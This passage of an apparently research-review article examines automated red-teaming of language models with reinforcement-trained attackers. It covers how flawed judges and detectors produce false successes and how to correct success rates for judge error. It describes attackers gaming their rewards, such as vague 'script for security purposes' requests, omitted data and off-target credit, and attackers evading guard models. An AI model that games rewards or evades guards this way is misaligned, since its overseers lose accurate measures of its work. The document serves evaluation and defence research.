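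Even with a sound success signal, new wording may not mean new kinds of attack. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined two prompt-injection attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, whose designers had tried to vary the text by rewarding randomness or distance between embeddings. Both attackers kept rephrasing a few strategies, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. PISmith had a higher success rate during training than RL-Hammer (68.75% against 33.39%). Yet an agent trained to resist PISmith's attacks later succumbed to 47.5% of unfamiliar attacks, compared with 27.5% for an agent trained on RL-Hammer's.

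He and colleagues instead break successful attacks down into a dictionary of recurring components, which are meant to represent strategies. An attack earns the novelty reward only if it succeeds and the existing components cannot account for it, so unusual but useless text earns nothing. They could require success because their simulated environments already checked whether the agent had carried out the injected task.

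## How attackers exploit flawed rewards

A novelty reward that counts only successful attacks still needs an evaluator to recognise success. Early in training, almost every attack fails, so even a fairly accurate evaluator can give most of its rewards to failed attacks.

### Why rare success makes errors costly

Suppose an attacker writes 10,000 attacks, and 1% of them really work. The judge credits 90% of the successes and, by mistake, 2% of the failures:

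- Of the 100 attacks that work, it credits 90.
- Of the 9,900 attacks that fail, it credits 198.

The judge therefore rewards 288 attacks, and 198 of them, or 69%, achieved nothing. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of successes that the judge credits, and f the share of failures that it credits. Then

false share of rewards = f(1 − p) / [s·p + f(1 − p)]

With the same judge and 10,000 attacks, the result depends heavily on p:

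| True success rate | Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | False share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 96% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 69% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 17% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 2% |

A judge that is good enough for a weak target can thus be nearly useless for a strong one. Catching more of the successes hardly helps. At a 1% success rate, 66% of the attacks the judge credited would still be failures even if it credited every success. The judge would have to credit only about 0.1% of failures to bring that share down to 10%.

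Real judges often do worse than 2%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated rewards, concludes that judges working from rubrics fail mostly by accepting too much. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with a panel of stronger models and found that it wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. On science questions, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. These are percentages of all criteria, so the share of unmet criteria that it wrongly credited was higher.

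If the errors were random, training would still favour working attacks. A working attack would earn 0.9 on average and a failed one 0.02, so the false rewards would mainly slow the attacker's learning. Errors do more harm when they cluster. Suppose the judge's false credits all come from one type of useless attack, which makes up 2.5% of the failures and gets credit 80% of the time. The overall error rate is still 2%, but the attacker can earn 0.8 on average by writing only that type, while a real technique that works one time in five earns only 0.18. Training would favour the useless attack, and the measured success rate would climb towards 80% while the true rate fell towards zero.

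### An attacker that asked for any script

Padmakumar and colleagues ran into a clustered error of this kind in their first experiments, before they turned to rubrics. They trained attackers for one goal at a time and took the reward directly from garak's detector for that goal. The three goals were raw ANSI escape sequences, image links that leak personal data, and malware.

Because the malware detector checks only for code, the attacker learned to ask for a "script for security purposes". The request is so vague that the target has little reason to refuse, and it often replied with code. The detector counted these replies as successes, although the attacker had not asked for malware and the target had not necessarily written any.

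The attackers also learned to copy. If the instruction contained a sample attack, the attacker might repeat it unless the reward penalised repetition. A copied attack may really work, so this trick doesn't depend on a mistake by the detector, but the red team learns nothing from it beyond what it had already put into the instruction.

Some of the other successes were also less serious than the goals suggest. Many escape sequences only format text, which is much less dangerous than changing how a terminal's ports work. In the data-leak task, the target usually had no personal data in its context, so the link often contained a placeholder instead of the user's address. The detector counted these links as leaks because they had the right form, although no data could have leaked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a comparable case, in which an attacker raised its score by exploiting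 a known bias of language models, which revealed nothing about the defence under test.

Padmakumar and colleagues saw little reward hacking with many goals and generated rubrics. They suggest that the detailed instructions and the variety of rewards kept the attacker from settling on a shortcut. This is plausible, because a vague request for a script might fail a rubric with five questions about what the code does, and a trick that works for one goal usually fails on the other fourteen. But GRPO compares attacks written for the same instruction, so a trick that works only for product keys still gets a high advantage whenever the goal is a product key. Having many goals means fewer attempts at each, which may delay the discovery of a trick without preventing it.

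The later experiment also removed the opportunities for the two known tricks. Malware was a held-out goal, so the attacker never received a reward for it and could not have learned the shortcut. The new instruction template described the goal and a disguise but contained no sample attack to copy. The researchers changed the goals, the evaluator and the instructions together. No run kept the malware goal and replaced only the detector with a rubric, so the experiment can't show that rubrics prevent this kind of hacking.

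Padmakumar and colleagues' evidence that little hacking occurred comes from reading samples, but they do not say how many they read. If 5% of credited attacks used a trick, a random sample of 20 would have a 36% chance of containing none. Even after 100 clean samples, the rate could still be about 3%. The reader also has to recognise the trick. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes typical exploits of rubric judges as flattery, self-praise and padding, which are hard to detect in raw training outputs because each output can look reasonable by itself.

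A systematic audit is more promising than casual reading. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test in which an automated auditor, without knowledge of the judge, flagged all six runs where hacking had occurred. For a red-teaming model, a person could check a fixed number of attacks credited as successes for each goal at several points in training. If a growing share of these attacks had actually failed, that would reveal hacking even if the person couldn't identify the trick.

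### Missing content, wrong goals and broken services

Liu and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia describe false wins in a system close to one in commercial use. Their target is a financial-services application with guardrails (filters that check user inputs and model replies). In each of 50 rounds, the attacker writes 12 attacks for each of four goals. A scorer rates each outcome from 0 to 1 for compliance with the bank's policy, and the attacker's reward is 1 minus that score. The team checked early results by hand and found that the rewards could overstate the number of real bypasses.

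Some false wins came from missing content. In this task, the attacker receives personal information, such as a phone number, and must hide it in a text so that a detector misses it. The reward is higher when the detector's confidence is lower. If the attacker leaves the number out, the detector correctly finds nothing, and the attacker is rewarded as if it had hidden the number. Changing one digit has a similar effect, because the detector may miss the altered number, which isn't the one the attacker had to hide.

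The remedy is a presence check, which gives no credit unless the attack contains the required value. OpenAI's filters for GPT-Red also check the attack itself before rewarding its effect. Liu and colleagues used a literal match during training, so their attacker could not earn a reward just by omitting the number. However, a literal match can reject a good attack that disguises the number with unusual characters or separators, even though a reader could still recover it.

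They therefore compared more flexible checks offline, on 800 pairs, each consisting of an attack and a value to look for. One check turned the text into an image, transcribed it with a text-recognition model and looked for the value in the transcript. It missed 19% of the values that were present and accepted 5% of those that were absent. Claude Opus 4.8, a general language model, missed 3.5% and accepted 3%. TypeSafe Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability of an answer to a fixed question instead of writing a verdict, did slightly better, at 3% and 2.5%. In training, accepting an absent value rewards cheating, while missing a well-disguised one discourages the skill the attacker is supposed to learn. The published comparison leaves out the direct match, which was the check used in training, so that check's accuracy is unknown.

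Off-target credit is harder to prevent. Liu and colleagues give an invented example in which the goal is to get a recipe for chocolate cake. The target gives no recipe but reveals somebody's email address and phone number, and the judge records a win. The leak is a real failure that a red team would want to know about, but crediting it to the recipe goal teaches the attacker that it can ignore its goal. The results then also show a weakness on the recipe goal that the target doesn't have. Beutel and colleagues' jailbreak attackers had learned much the same thing from a general moderation classifier.

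The remedy is to score each reply against the specific goal. Liu and colleagues' rule against crediting unrelated failures was also used during training, but it works only if the judge applies it correctly. A judge can correctly flag a reply as bad but misidentify the goal it satisfies. Similarly, 21% of the wrong credits that Mahmoud and colleagues found went to answers that merely covered the right topic.

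Liu and colleagues tested whether another model, Jev, could catch such mistakes, using the 274 false wins that Opus 4.8 had credited and one researcher had reviewed by hand. Jev rejected 223 of them, or 81%.

These cases cannot show how common off-target credit is. The team selected them because their explanations looked wrong, so they would not include false wins with convincing explanations. The paper also does not give the number of wins the team searched, so the 274 could be a large or tiny share of all the wins. Only one person reviewed the cases, so there is no measure of how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

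The 81% rejection rate also needs a comparison, because a judge that rejected everything would score 100%. On a broader set of logged attacks, Jev accepted 66.5% of the wins that Opus had recorded. It therefore rejected about a third of those wins, compared with 81% of the known false ones, which suggests that it can partly distinguish false wins from real ones. The broader set has no human labels, so it is unclear how many genuine successes Jev rejected.

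Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Laya, to imitate Opus, and its agreement with Opus rose from 52.7% to 92.3%. That does not necessarily make Laya a better judge, because a perfect copy of Opus would have credited all 274 false wins. The team did not run Laya on those false wins.

System failures were the third problem. A filter can be unavailable or "fail open", letting everything through when it stops working. The target may return an empty reply, and the judge may produce output that the program can't read. Scoring code that treats the absence of a block as a success can count any of these failures as a bypass.

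Liu and colleagues score an empty reply or an unreadable verdict as full compliance, which removes the false win. They then exclude the attempt from the update. The exclusion matters because a failed measurement gives no information about the attack. Suppose six of twelve attacks time out and receive a reward of 0, while the other six receive 0.3. Under their version of GRPO, the first six would get an advantage of −0.6 and the others +0.6, only because the service was working for the others. Attempts where a filter fails open are harder to exclude, because the reply looks ordinary. The red team would need the filter's own logs to know that it had stopped working.

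They also add 0.1 to the standard deviation when they compute advantages. This limits how far GRPO can magnify small differences in reward, so small fluctuations in a judge's scores have less influence on the attacker. In a group of eight with one reward of −0.2 and seven of 0, the lowest advantage is about −1.1 instead of −2.65.

Liu and colleagues used all these safeguards in training but report no run without them, so the safeguards' effect on the attacker is unknown. Jev, Laya and the other possible replacements were tested only offline.

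A related measure has better evidence from training. In *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker to hold conversations of up to five turns. The attacker tried several messages at each turn, and the system discarded conversations that had drifted from the goal or broken the required format. When the researchers trained an attacker without the drift check, its attack success rate (ASR) was lower on all three targets, for example falling from 71.5% to 61.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured ASR with GPT-4o rather than with the classifier that had supplied the reward.

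This supports keeping the attacker on its goal, but it does not show that the topic check stopped the attacker from being rewarded for unrelated harmful replies. The system first used the reward classifier to test whether the target had produced something harmful, and checked for drift only if it had not. A conversation that ended in an unrelated harmful reply could therefore count as a win. The gain may have come mostly from using less of the training on unproductive conversations.

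### Predicting which errors training will find

A judge can have many flaws that an attacker never discovers. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. Models trained against these judges learned to exploit six of the biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. A red team that could predict which flaws an attacker will exploit would know which to repair first.

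Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested such a prediction on mathematics answers, not on attacks. A judge compared each answer with the known solution and supplied the only reward. Judges of this kind sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a single bracket or a bare claim to be correct. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 of these patterns and gave each a score:

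exposure = N × propensity × false-positive rate

N is the number of answers per training step, here 256. Propensity is how often the model writes the pattern before reinforcement learning starts, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts it. Exposure is therefore the expected number of undeserved rewards per step at the start of training.

The untrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too few for training to reinforce. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, with each pattern replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. Across three versions of the model, each pattern appeared once at each level. This let them vary propensity without changing the judge. They recorded the exposure scores and then ran GRPO 36 times, with seven judges. A separate program that did not affect the reward checked which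 answers were really correct.

The model began to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. The table shows how often each score had correctly picked the first pattern. It also gives each score's AUROC for separating exploited patterns from the rest in 24 of the runs:

| Predictor | First exploited pattern picked correctly | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
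| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's general inaccuracy | cannot pick a pattern | 0.379 |

The last figure is below 0.5, so the more accurate judges were, if anything, easier to exploit. One judge labelled 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly but was exploited in all three runs on difficult problems. The model it was built from was 93.3% accurate and was exploited in only one of three runs. The more accurate judge accepted a single bracket as the answer to 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other, a weakness that a test on ordinary answers would not have revealed.

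Six further runs used only two patterns each, chosen so that the predictors gave different predictions. In one run, the model falsely claimed authority for its answer 2.13% of the time, and the judge accepted this on 61% of problems, for an exposure of 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3. The judge accepted the other pattern, an empty assurance that a proof exists, on 90% of problems, but the model wrote it only 0.59% of the time, for an exposure of 1.4. The model exploited the claim of authority first, as exposure predicted, and exposure also predicted correctly in the other five runs.

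Repairing one flaw did not make a judge safe. Lyu and colleagues repeated four earlier runs, using a program to reject one pattern in each. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern that the model had originally exploited, the model exploited a different one, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. Blocking the pattern with the highest false-positive rate did not change which pattern the model exploited first. Exposure predicts only which pattern the model exploits first. In several runs, the model later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more readily.

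All the exploitation occurred on difficult problems. GRPO's scaling made a reward on these problems count about 2.6 times as much, because few other answers in the group received one. If the same holds for red teaming, a well-defended target would make an attacker more likely to exploit the judge, as well as raising the share of rewards that are false.

No one has tested whether the prediction works for attackers. The experiments used one small model, 14 known patterns and propensities that the researchers had deliberately raised. Red teaming also places a target between the attacker and the judge, so the false-positive rate would have to measure how often a type of attack draws a reply that the judge wrongly credits. The request for a "script for security purposes" fits the pattern well, because the target often answered with code and the detector accepted any code it recognised.

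A red team could try a version of this audit before training. At the rates in the first calculation, the judge would credit about 115 of 4,000 attacks from the untrained attacker, and a person could read those in a day or so. About 79 would be false, and sorting them by type would show which mistakes the attacker is most likely to learn. The same check is also worth doing before fine-tuning an attacker on credited attacks, a method Perez and colleagues used. If 69% of those attacks had really failed, fine-tuning would make the attacker more likely to produce the patterns that fool the judge.

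### Separate judges and shared blind spots

An audit before training can't find tricks that the attacker hasn't tried yet. The usual remedy is to score attacks with a separate judge that has no influence on the reward. Guo and colleagues trained with a small guard classifier and tested with GPT-4o, counting an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gave the reply the highest of five harm ratings. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with three human experts' ratings on 132 exchanges. An attacker that had learned only the classifier's quirks would have done badly on this test.

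A separate judge is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this, though for defenders rather than attackers. It used Jev's probability that a reply was harmless as the reward for training safer chat models. Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 replies that people had labelled harmful, and confidently failed none that they had labelled harmless. A judge with this pattern of errors would give an attacker few false wins but would leave some real successes unrewarded. Jev's mistakes on the bank's false wins show that this may not hold for a different question.

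Two other guard models also missed many of the same 30 replies: Llama Guard 3 missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about three. After training, Jev confidently passed ten replies that people labelled harmful, and two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one of them. A separate judge can therefore wrongly confirm the first judge's result because it makes the same mistakes.

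Using two separate judges helps somewhat. When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard as the source of reward, the harm that WildGuard missed did not increase by Qwen3Guard's labels. By the labels of a second outside judge, gpt-oss-120b, it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of replies in one of the two runs. Most of the replies behind the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such replies unsafe, so a team relying on it alone would have missed the change.

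The form of the reward mattered too. With Jev's probability as the reward, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed, as measured by Qwen3Guard, fell in all 11 runs. When Lee and colleagues turned the same probability into a yes-or-no reward on Llama, that amount rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. A yes-or-no reward treats a reply just under the threshold the same as a completely harmless one, which may have weakened the incentive to improve. The ASR on HarmBench still fell with this reward, so the benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem. Nobody has made the same comparison for an attacker.

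Mahmoud and colleagues tried a check that needs no second judge. They sampled answers from the model being trained while it could see the rubric, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In four runs, this measure closely followed the score from a panel of stronger judges, and the two reached their best values within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising long after both had peaked. A team could use the measure to decide when to stop training, but it would need changes for red teaming, where the rubric describes the target's reply and the attacker writes only the prompt.

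Disagreement between judges does not prove hacking, because the second judge can also be wrong, as *Rubric Dropout* cautions about its own stronger judge. Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 replies from the end of training. Of the replies that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, only 13% received a final human label of "harmful". Qwen3Guard had therefore overstated the harm that Jev missed by a factor of at least seven. The two people also often disagreed, and they did not both label any reply in this group harmful.

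## Measuring attack success after training

The judge that supplied the training reward is a poor choice for the final test, because training rewarded the attacker for exploiting that judge's mistakes. A red team that started without a trusted evaluator therefore still needs one for the test. Testing requires far fewer judgments than training, and a few hundred replies labelled by people can be enough. A fallible judge can score the remaining replies if the team knows how often it makes each kind of mistake.

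### Correcting for a judge's errors

A judge's observed success rate mixes real successes that it credits with failures that it credits by mistake:

observed rate = true-positive rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for imperfect tests such as medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

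Suppose the judge marks 30% of attacks as successful, and is known to mark 90% of real successes and 10% of failures that way. The true success rate is then (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 25%. Out of 1,000 attacks, 250 succeed. The judge marks 225 of those and 75 of the 750 failures as successful, for a total of 300.

The team gets the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of replies that both people and the judge have labelled. *ATTCK-R* (2026) used 279 replies. Its judge wrongly labelled as violations 15 of the 157 replies that people considered harmless (9.6%) and missed 18 of the 122 that people considered violations (14.8%). These errors nearly cancelled out, giving a total of 119 violations against the human count of 122. But if a target actually failed 5% of the time, the same judge would report a failure rate of about 13%.

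Suppose the team calibrates its judge on the untrained attacker's outputs and then trains the attacker against that judge. The attacker finds a type of reply that the judge wrongly counts as a success, so the false-positive rate on its outputs rises from 10% to 50%, while the true success rate stays at 25%. Out of 1,000 attacks, the judge now credits 225 real successes and 375 failures, an observed rate of 60%. With the old calibration, the formula gives (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 62.5%, so the corrected estimate has risen from 25% to 62.5% even though the attacker hasn't improved.

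*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that a team can reuse a calibration for a different model only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Training an attacker against the judge is a direct way to change those rates, so the team has to label a new sample from the trained attacker. With the error rates from that sample, the formula gives (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 25% again.

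The new estimate is also less precise. With 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the original estimate a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points, even if the judge scored unlimited attacks. For the exploited judge, the margin is about 19 points. If the judge credited failures as often as successes, the denominator would be zero, and the success rate could not be estimated from any number of verdicts.

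Another method requires fewer labels because it labels only the attacks the judge credited. In the example, 75% of the credited attacks were real before training and 37.5% afterwards. Multiplying each percentage by the corresponding observed rate gives 22.5% both times. This estimate is slightly too low because it omits successes the judge missed, but it correctly shows that the attacker made no progress.

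The error rates must also be measured per the same unit as the success rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) ran into this problem because it had error rates for patterns of failure but success rates for single turns. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless replies as successes, and its errors are independent, it will count a success in about 10% of five-turn conversations in which every reply was harmless. Over five such conversations for the same goal, the chance of at least one false success is about 40%.

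### How reliable judges are on attacks

The oldest evaluators greatly overstated attack success. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024), five people rated each of 1,361 replies to 17 jailbreak methods. Counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success overstated the average human score by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also tended to rank the methods in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. The paper's own evaluator, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal 0 and otherwise averages how specific and how convincing the reply is. Its mean absolute error was 0.08, and it overstated the average human score by only 0.01.

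More recent results also look good on existing collections of attacks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators on two sets of human-labelled replies, using the same language model for the five that needed one. The best, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of 400 replies and 95.2% of another 330, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. A simpler judge, which gives one overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set, but over a third of the attacks it counted as successful had failed. The second set contained no refusals, which are the easiest failures to recognise.

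*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The researchers attacked four open models with several methods and kept only the replies that StrongREJECT flagged as harmful. Together with hired labellers, they rated 6,642 of these replies from 1 to 5, counting 3 or more as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each pair of attack and target, four other judges did little better than guessing, with an average accuracy given as 57% in one part of the paper and 53% in another.

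The selection of replies explains part of the difference. StrongREJECT had already removed the obvious refusals, so the other judges scored only the remaining cases. The audit doesn't show that judges are useless on attacks in general, but a red team often wants a second judge to do what was tested here, which is to separate real from false successes among the replies that the first judge counted as successful.

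The worst result was for Geisler and colleagues' attack, which searches for prompts using a judge's scores. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, one judge's AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than chance. Human ratings of harm did not rise consistently as the attacks became more optimised. Another attack, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, which gives it many chances to find a false positive. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

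StrongREJECT now needs correcting too, because it can overstate attack success. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) reports that StrongREJECT gave an ASR of 36.7% for one combination of attack and target. After people checked all 65 replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, the rate fell to 11.7%.

Published figures for agreement between automatic judges and people depend heavily on which replies were sampled, so they are hard to apply to a new attacker. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4 matched the majority of three people on 96 of 100 replies. The three people also almost always agreed with each other, so these were probably clear cases. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) deliberately included many replies on which automatic judges had disagreed. Its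 two human raters found 108 of 240 replies ambiguous even after discussion, and GPT-4o matched them on 103 of the other 132, or 78%.

Human labels also have limits. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two people labelled 288 outputs and agreed on 76% of them, less often than either agreed with the judge. An unclear definition of success may be part of the reason. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that red-teaming studies seldom state their criteria systematically, and that a judge's accuracy means little without them. For example, if a target willingly gives instructions that would not work, *A Coin Flip for Safety* may count the reply as harmful, while StrongREJECT is meant to give it a low score. A team should settle such cases in writing before labelling starts.

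### What each test can reveal

No single test covers every way in which a trained attacker can disappoint. The table compares five common ones.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it may share with training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from another model family | Successes that depended on the training judge's peculiarities | Mistakes that many judges make, or the same loose criterion |
| Program check | Credited attacks where the required event never happened | Omissions in the script, if the reward used similar code |
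| Blind human labels | False successes that a reader can recognise | A vague criterion, or a harm that only an expert could recognise |
| Held-out goals | Attacks that work only on the training goals | The errors of whichever judge scores them |
| Held-out targets | Attacks that work only on the training target | The same judge errors, if the new targets reply similarly |

The choice of judge can substantially change the measured success rate. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, success rates from two recent judges differed by about 30% on two of the targets. *ShallowDefend* (2026) likewise found only moderate correlations between judges' verdicts on the same replies.

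Agreement among judges is also weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was right on 54% of replies overall, but on only 17% of the replies that the other three all misjudged.

Program checks avoid this problem when the failure is an event. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which studies attacks on agents, compared two judges' verdicts with records of what the agents had done. The judges were right on 94% and 98% of the sampled cases. Every mistake was a false success, where the judge reported an effect that the record did not show.

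A script may miss failures that its author did not anticipate, so combining it with a judge can help. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, counts the violations that a program verifies and has a judge review the remaining runs. It then applies the correction formula to the fraction of those runs that the judge flags. Suppose the program confirms violations in 20% of runs, and the judge from the first example flags 30% of the others. The correction reduces that 30% to 25%, so the total is 20% + 0.8 × 25% = 40%. The judge's error rates must be measured on runs that the program did not flag, since the judge reviews only those.

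Human labels are the most direct check when success depends on meaning. The labellers should not know the judge's verdict or which attacker wrote the prompt, because either could influence them. They should also label some replies that the judge rejected. Labelling only the replies the judge counted as successes, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, shows how many of those successes are false but not how many real ones the judge missed.

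Testing on held-out goals and targets measures whether the attacker's skill carries over. Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker, for example, showed a much smaller gain on held-out goals. But these tests don't correct for a lenient judge. If the judge credits any reply that contains code, an attacker that asks for a harmless script can score well on many new goals and targets.

### DialTree as a worked case

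Guo and colleagues combined several of these tests to evaluate DialTree, their multi-turn attacker. They trained it on 500 goals against Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, using rewards from HarmAug-Guard, a classifier that had wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless requests in one benchmark and 7% in another. They then tested it on 200 other goals and 12 other targets, counting an attack as successful only when GPT-4o gave its highest harm rating.

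DialTree's average success rate was 81.5%, compared with about 37% for the same attacker before reinforcement learning. Its success rate against Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 1.5% to 71%. This is good evidence that the attacker had learned more than the weaknesses of one small classifier or target. GPT-4o judged its own replies when it was the target, but excluding that target changes the average by less than one point.

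Three experts, all among the paper's own researchers, checked GPT-4o's ratings on 132 exchanges. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.747, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Guo and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but they do not report how often GPT-4o gave its highest rating by mistake, and this false-positive rate cannot be calculated from kappa alone. For example, if 50 of the 132 replies were really harmful and the ratings were simply yes or no, a kappa of about 0.75 could come from 16 false positives, a rate of 20%, or from 15 missed successes and no false positives.

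The difference matters because a conversation has up to five replies and counts as a success if any one of them gets the top rating. If GPT-4o wrongly gave that rating to 20% of harmless replies, independently, it would count about two thirds of failed conversations as successes. The true success rate could then be as low as 44%, rather than the reported 81.5%. Before reinforcement learning, the attacker scored only 1.5% against Claude, which suggests that GPT-4o rarely made this mistake on those replies. But Claude probably refused most of that attacker's requests outright, and refusals are easy to judge. The trained attacker drew longer and more cooperative replies, where mistakes are more likely. The 81.5% may well be close to the true rate, but the published check cannot establish that.

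In another experiment, Guo and colleagues put guard models around three targets and counted an attack as successful only if the guard classified both the prompt and the reply as safe while GPT-4o rated the reply as harmful. With Llama Guard 3 protecting Llama-3.1-8B, DialTree still succeeded on 76.5% of goals, down from 81.5%. In every one of those successes, the guard's rating of the reply differed from GPT-4o's. Guo and colleagues take the result as evidence that the attacker evades guard models, which is plausible, but the guard may have been right in some of these cases. Blind human labels for 100 of them would have helped to settle this.

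The labellers would also need to see the original goal. The 132 exchanges paired the attacker's message with the target's reply, so the human check mainly tested whether replies were harmful and gave less evidence about off-target credit.

### What to report

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare without details of the test. *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that its attacker succeeded against GPT-4o on 62% of HarmBench goals. DialTree's researchers, a separate group, got 27% when they ran Jailbreak-R1 against GPT-4o on HarmBench goals. The first figure counts successes as judged by HarmBench's classifier, while the second counts those that received the highest rating from GPT-4o as judge in a single attempt. The versions of GPT-4o and the exact sets of goals may also have differed. *Jailbreak-R1* lists HarmBench among the sources of its training goals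 and does not explain how it kept the test goals separate.

A report should name the evaluator that produced each success rate, state its criterion and threshold, and say whether it was used in training. It should also give the evaluator's true-positive and false-positive rates on the trained attacker's own outputs, and the number of labels used to calculate them. Agreement figures from another paper or from the untrained attacker cannot replace these rates. Repeated training runs are also useful because they show how much the success rate varies. Across five runs of DialTree, its standard deviation was between 3 and 11 percentage points for the commercial targets listed.

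The number of attempts per goal can change the result just as much. DialTree succeeded against Claude 4 Sonnet on 71% of goals with one attempt and on 96.5% with five. Extra attempts give the attacker more chances to succeed, but they also give the evaluator more chances to make a mistake, so the team should recheck the evaluator's error rate at the higher number of attempts.

Diversity figures should cover only confirmed successes. *Jailbreak-R1* measures the diversity of all the prompts its attacker writes, including those that fail. Even measuring only the attacks that a judge counts as successful may not be enough. Suppose a judge counts 60 attacks as successful, but only 22 really are, and those all use the same role-play. The other 38 are varied, odd questions that confused the judge. The 60 prompts would look diverse, but the developers would have only one weakness to fix. Whoever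 confirms the successes can also sort them by how they worked, so that the report can give the number of distinct weaknesses alongside the success rate.
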